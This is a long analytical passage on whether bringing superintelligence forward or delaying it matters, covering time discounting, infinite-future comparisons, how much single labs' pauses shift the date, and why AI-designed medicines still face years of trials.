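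The person-affecting view implies that human extinction would be bad only for the people it killed and for earlier people whose projects it ruined. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom put the direct loss at about 40 years of life for each person, which would be a terrible disaster but comparable to poverty or disease. Anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than that has a reason to give unborn lives some weight, though not necessarily full weight. Even a small weight is a great deal when multiplied by 10²¹ lives a year.

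Critics find that conclusion hard to accept. An article in The New York Review of Books complains that Ord doesn't explain why we should make sacrifices for potential people who won't exist unless we make them. The reviewer agrees with Ord that we shouldn't discount the far future, but worries that giving it full weight would make us "moral slaves" to it. This objection concerns how much we have a duty to sacrifice, so someone could accept it and still agree that it would be better to settle the stars sooner.

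Another objection is that the extra lives might be barely worth living if populations grew until everyone was poor. According to a 2007 post on the Bayesian Investor blog, the chance of such a future would have to be well above 50 per cent to change Bostrom's priorities much. The objection does not apply if life after the Singularity is far better, as assumed here.

Uncertainty about the distant future is harder to exclude. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we have no idea which present actions will do good or harm after a billion years, and that even if we could guess, the expected effects would be negligible. Much of the loss from delay would occur at least that far in the future. Even the Virgo Cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is 50 million light years from Earth, so a one-year lead would have to last at least 50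 million years to make any difference there. Ships that left a year later but travelled faster by one part in 50 million would catch up by the time they arrived. Under the equal quality assumption, later ships wouldn't be faster, but a real civilisation might easily lose a year along the way.

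## Impatience, discounting and futures without an end

Most of the people counted in the cosmic sums would live millions of years from now, and someone might care less about them for that reason alone. If a good counts for 3 per cent less with each year of waiting, more than 10 trillion lives a thousand years from now matter as much as one life today. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the loss from delay would still be enormous under a modest discount, but for that to hold for distant galaxies, the rate would have to be tiny. Even at 0.0001 per cent a year, 10²³ people living 50 million years from now would count for about as much as 20 people today.

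Impatience can therefore weaken the case for speed, although people often assume it is the whole case for it. People can want something sooner because they will get more of it or because they prefer to have it early. The village that got clean water a year early had the first reason. Only the second is impatience, or pure time preference: counting a good for less merely because it comes later. Ord's example is a person who would rather have one treat now than two later.

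### Wealth, risk and impatience

Economists also discount future benefits for reasons that have nothing to do with impatience. One is that people may be richer later, and an extra pound does less for a rich person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the yearly discount rate for consumption is

ρ + σ × g,

where ρ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In a 1994 study of climate change, the economist William Nordhaus used 3 per cent for ρ and 1 for σ. If consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, those values give a rate of 5 per cent. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review used 0.1 per cent for ρ and the same σ, which would give 2.1 per cent.

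Only ρ matters for the value of an earlier Singularity, because the curve of instantaneous value measures how good life is, not how much money people have. A year at 100 therefore counts as 100 however rich everyone is by then.

Risk is another reason to discount. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live can't affect the value of their happiness, but allowed that our effects on later people are less certain. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of dying out, multiplying future value by the chance of survival has the same effect as discounting it at 0.1 per cent a year. Bostrom includes each person's risk of death separately, so his model's discount rate represents only impatience.

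It isn't clear how impatient people really are. Ord points out that experiments can't easily distinguish a considered preference for early benefits from weakness of will. People are roughly indifferent to the timing of a benefit that goes to someone else, such as their children or a future generation.

### Whether impatience is a good reason

The best-known attack on pure time preference is in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Twenty years later, the economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Ord names Arthur Pigou as another eminent economist who rejected it, and says most moral philosophers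 agree. Their main reason, which comes from Sidgwick, is that a person's suffering is no less bad because it happens in 2100.

Ramsey had been less strict a few years earlier, when he discounted the far future in an after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal attitude in the talk and public policy in the paper. The two differ because a man who cares less about his own old age harms only himself, while a government that discounts future generations puts their interests below those of its present citizens.

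One argument for discounting is that perfect patience demands too much of people alive now. Invested money grows, so a patient planner has reason to keep saving. Ramsey himself estimated that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it. In a simple model with a 5 per cent return on investment, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that Stern's values imply saving 98 per cent of national output, while Nordhaus's imply 40 per cent. A patient society might likewise have to give up nearly everything to hasten the Singularity.

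A higher σ also avoids this result, because it gives more weight to people who consume less, and in a growing economy those are the people alive now. In the same model, a society with no pure time preference would save 67 per cent if σ were 1.5, and 33 per cent if it were 3. We can therefore object to extreme sacrifices by the present generation without treating later people's well-being as less important.

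The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a stronger argument for discounting that doesn't rely on impatience. If the future never ends, its total value may be infinite, and we can't choose the largest of several infinite totals. Suppose we instead score every possible endless future. It seems reasonable that the score should rise if one generation becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off, and that nearly identical futures should get nearly identical scores. Koopmans and the economist Peter Diamond showed that a score with both properties can't treat all generations equally.

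In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that if the population grows for ever, his model has no best plan that gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live. He concluded that an endless future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete, impartial ranking of endless futures, but they don't justify the rates that economists use. A rate of 0.0001 per cent a year would satisfy the two requirements just as well as 3 per cent. Discounting also doesn't guarantee a finite sum. If value grows at 4 per cent a year for ever, the total is still infinite at a 3 per cent discount rate. Ord avoids the difficulty by considering only futures that end eventually. To decide whether an earlier Singularity is better, we have to compare only two histories, and we can often do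 that without scoring either.

### Taking from later people

Ord objected that bringing the Singularity forward by a year might also bring the end of humanity forward by a year. In the running example, people would then gain 99 in year 20 but lose 100 at the end of history, which a patient person counts as a net loss.

Impatience reverses that result. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the gain in year 20 counts for about 55 units and the loss at the end counts for about a hundred-billionth of a unit. A rate of just 0.001 per cent makes the gain and the loss equal.

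In the Forethought essay, Ord describes this kind of argument as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". It succeeds only because society doesn't care much about the people who lose out at the end. Ord finds this very troubling, and far from the wholehearted endorsement that supporters of progress want. He adds that economists who assume pure time preference are likely to miss the problem, because discounting shrinks losses at the end of history to almost nothing.

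Giving priority to the worse off doesn't justify taking 100 from one generation to give another 99. "Robbing" may seem a harsh word for this, especially since the people who gain would otherwise have been much worse off, but the net effect is that history has one fewer poor year. If that year was worth living through, giving extra weight to the people in it makes the loss larger.

Some defenders of progress reply that the discount rate should be slightly above zero because nobody knows how long humanity will last. Whether this risk-based reason answers Ord depends on where the risk comes from. The patient argument for speed already works if the risk comes from asteroids, but if it comes from a future invention, applying the same discount to each calendar date assumes away the problem Ord raised.

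The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that advanced civilisation may last only another 600 or 700 years. A short future makes faster growth more important relative to protecting the distant future, even without impatience. But this doesn't answer Ord either, because if bringing the Singularity forward also brings the end forward, the loss from the earlier end is the same however long the future is.

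### What a 3 per cent rate does to the cost of delay

People alive today can be impatient about their own lives without taking anything from later generations. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 1,400 years that they can expect after the Singularity in Bostrom's model are worth about 33 years now, and the 40 years without it about 18. Without AI risk, delaying the Singularity from today then costs each person about

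(m0 + ρ) / (m1 + ρ) − 1 = 0.055 / 0.0307 − 1 ≈ 0.8

discounted life-years for the first year of delay, instead of the 34 life-years in the undiscounted model.

The 0.8 comes from deaths during the year. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die, and each loses 33 discounted years, for an average loss of 0.8 across the population. Everyone also waits a year longer for the benefits, which makes them worth 3 per cent less, a loss of about 1. But people gain a year of ordinary life before the Singularity, also worth 1, which roughly offsets the loss from waiting.

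Impatience therefore makes each death before the Singularity a much smaller loss, because most of the 1,400 years are far away, but it also makes waiting itself a loss. If life afterwards is twice as good, the benefits are worth 65 discounted years instead of 33. The loss from deaths is then 1.6 years and the loss from waiting is 2, so the total is about 2.6 after subtracting the ordinary year.

The table gives the cost of the first year's delay for several discount rates, measured in discounted years of ordinary life.

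| Discount rate | Life afterwards no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 69 | 349 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 24 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 14 |

Discounting greatly reduces the loss from delaying the Singularity, but never makes delay preferable. At very high discount rates, the loss approaches the difference in quality between a year after the Singularity and a year before it. Someone that impatient cares only about the immediate future, which would still be better after the Singularity. If life afterwards is 100 times as good, the loss approaches 99 times the value of a year before it.

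With the actual number of deaths, a 3 per cent discount rate reduces the loss from 9.8 years to 0.23, or about 12 weeks. If life after the Singularity is 100 times as good, the loss falls from 1,075 to about 122. An impatient person therefore has little reason to hurry just to live longer, but still has a strong reason if life would be much better.

This also helps to explain why discounting sometimes favours waiting and sometimes favours haste in Bostrom's model with AI risk, where waiting makes the Singularity safer. If life afterwards is no better than before, the benefit of success is mostly extra years in the distant future. Discounting shrinks that benefit, while the danger of dying soon in a catastrophe keeps nearly its full weight, so waiting for safer AI becomes more attractive. If life afterwards is much better, an impatient person also loses a lot by postponing it, and that loss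 can outweigh the first effect.

For example, suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year. Under Bostrom's formulas, without discounting, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is below about 19 per cent, whether life afterwards is as good as it is now or twice as good. A 3 per cent discount rate lowers that limit to 15 per cent if life is no better, but raises it to 25 per cent if life is twice as good. At this pace of safety research, discounting favours launching sooner if life after the Singularity is more than about 1.2 times as good as life now.

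These calculations use a constant discount rate. Bostrom notes that people often discount the next few moments much more steeply, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be about 50 per cent a minute to explain the swimmer's behaviour. People who felt this way about superintelligence might set a launch date, postpone the launch when the day arrived, and do the same at every later date. Such impatience leads to delay only if the launch has some immediate drawback or danger. If a good outcome is certain and the benefits start at once, an impatient person has no reason to wait.

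### When both totals are infinite

If nobody discounts and the future never ends, life in the running example stays at 100 forever after the Singularity. The total is then infinite whether the Singularity comes in year 19 or year 20. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so subtracting one total from the other doesn't show whether the earlier date makes a difference.

We can still add up both histories to the same date and compare them. By year 20, the default history has produced 20 units and the one with the earlier Singularity has produced 119. By year 21, the totals are 120 and 219. The lead is 99 at every later date, however far ahead we look. With a permanent plateau, the lead always settles at

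(plateau value − present value) × time advanced,

which is Ord's formula for a future with a fixed end date.

Economists call this way of comparing histories the overtaking criterion. One history is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never smaller than the other's. The criterion treats every year equally and works even if both totals are infinite.

Ramsey had already found another way to compare endless futures. He called the highest level of enjoyment that a society can reach "Bliss" and added up how far life falls short of it over time. In the example, the shortfall is 99 a year until the Singularity and zero afterwards. The total shortfall is 1,980 by default and 1,881 with the earlier Singularity, so the earlier date is again better by 99.

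Ramsey's paper also contains an argument from the economist John Maynard Keynes that closely resembles Ord's formula. If a nation saves a little less this year, it reaches Bliss slightly later, so it spends a fraction of a year at its present level instead of at Bliss. The loss is the difference between the two levels multiplied by the length of the delay.

If the value of each year keeps rising for ever instead of reaching a plateau, the earlier Singularity's lead over the later one keeps rising too. This would be true of Koopmans's growing population if everyone's well-being counted equally. Such a population might have no best savings plan, but an earlier Singularity would still be better than a later one.

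Suppose instead that life after the Singularity alternates for ever between centuries at 100 and centuries at 0.5. The history in which the Singularity comes a year sooner leads by 99 during the good centuries and trails by 0.5 during the bad ones. Neither history stays ahead, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank them.

Infinite sums can also arise when humanity is certain to die out. Ord mentions the case where the chance of surviving to year t is proportional to 1/t. Every possible future is then finite, but their average length is infinite, because very long futures don't become unlikely quickly enough. We would have to compare expected values up to each date, as with a future that never ends.

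### The comparison with a Ponzi scheme

Ord distrusts the assumption of an endless future. If the future never ends, advancing progress by a year gives people in year 20 the life that people in year 21 would have had, people in year 21 the life of year 22, and so on for ever. Ord says this troublingly resembles a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. An ordinary Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, and it collapses when new money runs out.

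If the plateau lasts for ever, however, people between years 19 and 20 gain 99 and nobody loses anything, because everyone later lives at 100 in both histories. A Ponzi scheme harms people because it eventually runs out of investors, whereas an endless future has no final year in which a loss could fall.

The comparison is more useful as a warning against treating a very long future as endless. If the end of humanity moves with the Singularity, bringing the Singularity forward loses 1 unit however long a finite future lasts, but assuming no end gives a gain of 99. An economist who models a long future as endless therefore gets the same answer as one who assumes a fixed end, perhaps without realizing it.

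The comparison also fits a society that lives on borrowed resources. Ramsey's model had no final date, but he still ruled out a nation going ever deeper into debt to foreigners. A civilisation with a fixed stock of energy faces a similar limit, because any energy it uses early is unavailable later.

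## How much earlier, and compared with what date

If the Singularity is inevitable, someone who helps to build the first greater-than-human intelligence can take credit only for the time between the new date and the default date. In the running example, 1,000 years are worth 1,000 units without a Singularity and 98,020 units with one in year 20. That person can't claim the difference of 97,020, because the Singularity would have happened anyway. Moving the date from year 20 to year 19 adds only 99 units, about a thousandth as much, and moving it three days earlier adds about 0.8.

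### Breakthroughs that would have happened anyway

Ord raises this problem for speed-ups, which are lasting increases in the rate of progress. If a speed-up is possible at all, it will probably happen eventually, because a group that misses the chance leaves it open to others. Such an event is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than it needs. Whoever makes it happen first changes only its date, and so achieves an advancement. The speed-up looks enormously valuable if we instead compare a world that has it with a world that never gets it.

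The first farmers brought farming forward only by the time it would have taken the next group to invent it. Ord is less sure about the industrial revolution, because scholars disagree about whether it would ever have happened if it had not started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet was invented only once, so its inventors may have produced a real speed-up. An inevitable Singularity is like farming, because starting it sooner brings it forward only from the date when it would have happened anyway.

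Overdetermination also makes credit hard to divide. Suppose two companies would each reach superintelligence in month 24, and a third would reach it in month 30. If either of the first two gave up, the other would still arrive in month 24, so neither alone changes the date. Together they bring it forward by six months. An engineer deciding whether to join one of them should therefore use a different baseline from a government deciding whether to shut down both. The engineer should use the date that everybody else's efforts would produce, including those of other people who want to hasten the Singularity.

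### How a lead fades

The time saved can also shrink before the Singularity arrives. In an online discussion of Ord's framework, a reader argued that the measurable effects of good works, for instance in global health, seem to fade to nothing within years, decades or at most centuries. Ord responded with the example of James Clerk Maxwell, the nineteenth-century physicist who worked out the laws of electromagnetism. Without Maxwell, somebody else would probably have discovered them later, and the discoveries that built on them would have come later too. Ord agreed that Maxwell's influence could shrink over time, but doubted that it would vanish until people had discovered practically everything that follows from electromagnetism.

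The reader asked why it wouldn't fall to almost zero much sooner. Ord had no measurements and hoped others would look for some. He added that a lasting advancement is only one possible model of what a discovery does.

How quickly a lead fades probably depends on what drives progress. If each discovery depended only on earlier ones, a field that was a month ahead would reach every later discovery a month early, however fast progress became. But some of what researchers need, such as new graduates and factories, becomes available on the same date whether or not a discovery came early. A field that is ahead may have to wait for these, which would shrink its lead over the default history.

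A lead changes the Singularity's date only by the amount that remains when the Singularity arrives. If leads lost half their length every ten years, a month gained today would bring a Singularity two years away 26 days closer, but one 50 years away only about one day closer.

### What it takes to move the date

Ord guesses that advancing history by a year takes a year's effort from everyone alive. If so, and if the time saved is proportional to the effort, one person's year of work brings history forward by about four thousandths of a second, and bringing it forward by a day would take more than 22 million person-years of work.

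Bringing only the Singularity forward should be much easier, since far fewer people work on it. Suppose 50,000 people did all the research that mattered. One additional person-year of work would then bring it forward by about ten minutes, and 137 additional people working for a year could bring it forward by a day. These figures are optimistic, because extra researchers rarely speed up research in proportion to their number.

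*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple model of how much more work researchers must do to double the pace of AI progress. An AI system's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. To double the pace of progress without more hardware, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers need to do four to nine times as much work.

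For small changes, 1 per cent more labour would make software progress about 0.5 per cent faster and overall progress perhaps 0.3 per cent faster. If the whole field kept up this extra labour for the last two years before the Singularity, the Singularity would arrive about two days sooner. This fits Ord's guess that realistic advancements are a matter of days.

Much of the extra labour now comes from AI itself. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts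 for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to the harder, vaguer work that a Singularity requires. But Cotra calculates that doubling the pace would by now take about ten times as much labour, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The two figures agree well, though neither is precise.

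Companies use AI in research because it helps them compete, so the resulting acceleration is mostly part of the default history and makes the default date earlier. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't mean that somebody has hastened the Singularity in the sense that matters here. If four years of progress at the old pace remained, doubling the pace would bring the Singularity in two years. METR would not be surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would bring it in 3.1 or 1.3 years.

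Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, with a median of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows it down. Someone who brought superintelligence forward by three days could never observe the difference, because its arrival date is uncertain by a year or more. This uncertainty doesn't reduce the expected gain if three days are worth the same whatever the arrival date.

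### Why six weeks at one company become days

A recent delay is a rough test of how far one company can move the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

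The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate how far the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The main reason is that research and development continue during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the January run can use what they find. The company gets its next large model later, but that model may be better than the one it would have started training in November. The run is also only one step towards superintelligence, and the steps after it depend on research and hardware development that haven't stopped.

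Competition limits the effect further. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If another company is going to reach the Singularity first anyway, a delay at Anthropic changes the date only by depriving other companies of ideas they would have copied.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks of the pause on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company would have lost less than six weeks compared with what it would have done otherwise. Amodei's statement that Anthropic chose the delay to meet a higher standard counts against this possibility.

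A shorter interruption can cause a longer delay if it slows the research. Anthropic has also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

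The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. But it is still modest, because while they wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

### From one project's lead to the world's date

The same reasoning applies to a project that tries to hasten the Singularity. Suppose company A will reach superintelligence in month 24 and company B in month 26, with nobody else close. Half of each company's progress comes from hardware and half from software. A team at B makes a discovery that puts B's software six months ahead of where it would have been.

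B's six-month lead in software brings its date forward by only three months, from month 26 to month 23, because hardware supplies half of the progress and B's chips still arrive on the same dates. The team has also used up some of the easier ideas. If B's software therefore improves about 4 per cent more slowly from then on, its date slips back to month 23.5.

The world was already going to have superintelligence in month 24, so the discovery brings the Singularity forward by half a month. In the running example, that is worth about 4 units, while someone who counted the full six months would expect almost 50.

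If A learned of the discovery at once, A would arrive around month 21.4, and the Singularity would come about two and a half months sooner instead of two weeks. Publishing an idea can therefore move the date more than keeping it for a competitive advantage. A company can also hasten the Singularity without reaching it first, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If nobody copied the idea and the team worked for a company due to finish in month 30, the discovery would not change the date, because the company would still arrive after A.

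The Singularity arrives when the first project reaches it, so hastening it is easier than delaying it. One project can bring it forward by overtaking the leader, but postponing it requires every project near the front to slow down. If A closed, B would still arrive in month 26. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even if every American company stopped for good, the Singularity might come only about a year later, unless Chinese developers depend heavily on American discoveries.

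Collective action can shift the date by much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. That would be about 12 years later than Jurkovic's date of early 2028.

Slowing the growth of computing power is one way to achieve a long delay. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. A milestone two years away would be four years away instead. The model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2025, because METR has found that AI assistance now drives most of Anthropic's acceleration.

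The date is therefore hard for one project to move very far but could be easy for governments to move by years.

### Borrowed speed and stored hardware

Some of the time gained early may be lost later. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI contributed much, companies compensated by hiring more people and buying more hardware. If they don't buy hardware any faster, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace at double the old rate.

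If that help remained but stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace. The field would keep most of its lead but not extend it, which is an advancement. If the help were only temporary, the lead would shrink, because the usual number of researchers would face harder problems. A crash programme that doubles its staff for a year and then disbands would therefore probably bring the Singularity forward by less time than it appears to have saved when it ends.

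Part of a delay can be made up later in the same way. Suppose superintelligence needs eight more doublings of effective computing power, and hardware and software each provide two a year. It would then arrive in two years. If governments stop all AI research and training for a year, starting today, how much this delays superintelligence depends on how much hardware improves during that year.

| Hardware | Years until superintelligence | Delay caused by the one-year pause |
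|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing during the pause | 2.5 | 6 months |
| Stops growing during the pause, then resumes | 3 | 12 months |
| Stops growing, then resumes at half the old rate | 3.7 | 20 months |

In the first row, chips accumulate during the pause, but nobody may train on them. When the pause ends, two of the eight doublings are already available, and the remaining six take 18 months. AI policy researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been, and either the limits end suddenly or developers evade them. Raising the limit gradually would avoid a sudden jump.

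Software improvements can also accumulate if a pause stops training but allows research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore proposes making companies wait before they use a new model internally, but letting them continue to train it.

An overhang can shorten the period that a pause is meant to lengthen. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and restarting before the critical period may give people the same amount of time during it, or less. In the first row, if the critical period is the last six doublings, it takes 18 months with or without the pause. If it is the last seven, it takes 21 months by default but only 18 after the pause, because the field uses the stored chips to complete the first of the seven doublings at once.

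The third row represents the opposite worry. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause could scare investors away, leaving only the slower, long-term improvement in chips, and progress might be hard to restart.

Which row is most realistic probably depends on the length of the pause. Chipmakers and data-centre builders work on orders placed long before, so a pause of a few weeks would hardly affect them, and developers could make up much of the lost time. A pause of several years would leave investors with expensive hardware that earned little, giving them good reason to stop buying more. Each year of such a pause could delay the Singularity by a year or more.

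## How large the benefits are and how fast they reach people

In the running example, life jumps from 1 to 100 on the day of the Singularity. A real Singularity would produce discoveries first, and most would help nobody until people had tested them, built something from them and paid for it. So the value of an earlier Singularity depends on how much better life becomes and on whether earlier discoveries also make the benefits arrive sooner.

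### A century of medicine in a decade

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that once AI can do everything top biomedical researchers do, companies could run hundreds of millions of AI researchers. The world now has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, so this would be more than a thousand times the present effort. Piper concludes that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of getting one within years of such AI. Piper still wants AI development to slow down, because the risk of catastrophe seems too high.

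The claim depends on how much extra researchers speed up research. Suppose the AI arrives in 2040, when the cure is 160 years away at the old pace. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a thousand times the effort makes research about 32 times as fast, and the cure takes five years. If progress grows with the cube root, the cure takes 16 years. But some of the work may involve waiting that extra researchers can't shorten, such as watching whether patients relapse. If waiting makes up a tenth of the 160 years, it takes 16 years by itself, and the total is about 21 years even if the rest of the work speeds up with the square root of effort.

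In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects that with "powerful AI", 50 to 100 years of biological progress would still take 5 to 10 years. His definition of powerful AI, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, requires it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

Amodei starts from the history of biology. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because many discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI researchers could pursue them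 at once. But Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since experiments take time and some have to follow others.

Amodei expects AI to keep improving over the decade, but he thinks things other than intelligence will limit progress, so that further intelligence adds less and less. This is a possible reply to the objection that he gives no reason why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for that long. If he is wrong about the limits, his estimate is too low.

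Even on these figures, the benefit of hastening the Singularity by a year is much smaller than a whole century of progress. Suppose medicine advances at ten times its usual pace from 2040 to 2050 and then returns to the old pace. By 2045, doctors can do what they otherwise could have done in 2090. If the burst starts in 2039 instead, they reach the level of 2099 by 2045. This nine-year lead lasts until 2049 and disappears by 2050, when medicine reaches the level of 2140 in both cases. For patients who need treatment during that decade, nine years of progress could easily decide whether they live.

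### Why medicine is slower than mathematics

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also criticise people who point to clinical trials as the obstacle without asking whether trials could be faster.

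The criticism of Amodei is partly unfair, since much of his essay is about obstacles. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to detect such a small effect and weigh it against the side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they worked very well, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects treatments that good to take about a year each.

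Treatments for ageing are harder to test, because their effects on lifespan take decades to appear. Amodei notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing that they had. This is a problem for the argument from daily deaths, which depends mostly on ending ageing. If doctors waited for proof that a treatment added decades of life, many of the people it could have saved would die in the meantime. To save them, doctors would need an earlier sign that the treatment worked, or patients willing to take it without one.

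Mathematics has no such wait. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the solution in September 2026, according to Live Science. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A computer can check a proof step by step, and then the work is finished, but it can't check a medicine that way because nobody has a complete description of the body.

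The drug rentosertib shows how long trials can take after AI has designed a drug. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The design took 18 months and was finished in 2021, according to *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*. The first patient in the final-stage trial took the drug in September 2026, and the main results should come in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would still have to wait about eight years for those results. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts typical survival at two to four years after diagnosis, so most people who had the disease in 2021 will die before anyone knows whether the drug works.

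The results so far are promising but limited. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. Based on the margins of error reported by AJMC, a medical news outlet, the true average change could be anywhere from a gain of 11 to a gain of 186 millilitres with the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 with the placebo, so the ranges overlap. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, points out that several well-funded drugs for this disease have already failed. The new trial will follow 320 patients for a year.

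Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. In a final-stage trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of psoriasis patients, against 13.9 per cent for a rival drug (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers identified the compound in 2020 using both physics simulation and machine learning, but their head of research objects to calling it the first AI drug. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

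These drugs come from the AI of 2020 and 2021, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could design, but better evidence about how long testing takes under present rules. Some of that time looks avoidable. More than two years passed between the end of rentosertib's 71-patient trial in June 2024 and the start of the next large one. Testing drugs that fail also wastes time. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass the third, so only 6 or 7 per cent get through all three. An AI that chose better candidates could therefore bring cures sooner even if each trial took as long as it does now.

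### From approval to use

An approved invention still has to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI takes decades to do so in fields where mistakes can kill. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

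Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI and see results from it. About a quarter of US companies use AI, though the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Evidence of productivity gains is scarce, according to Wilkins (2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

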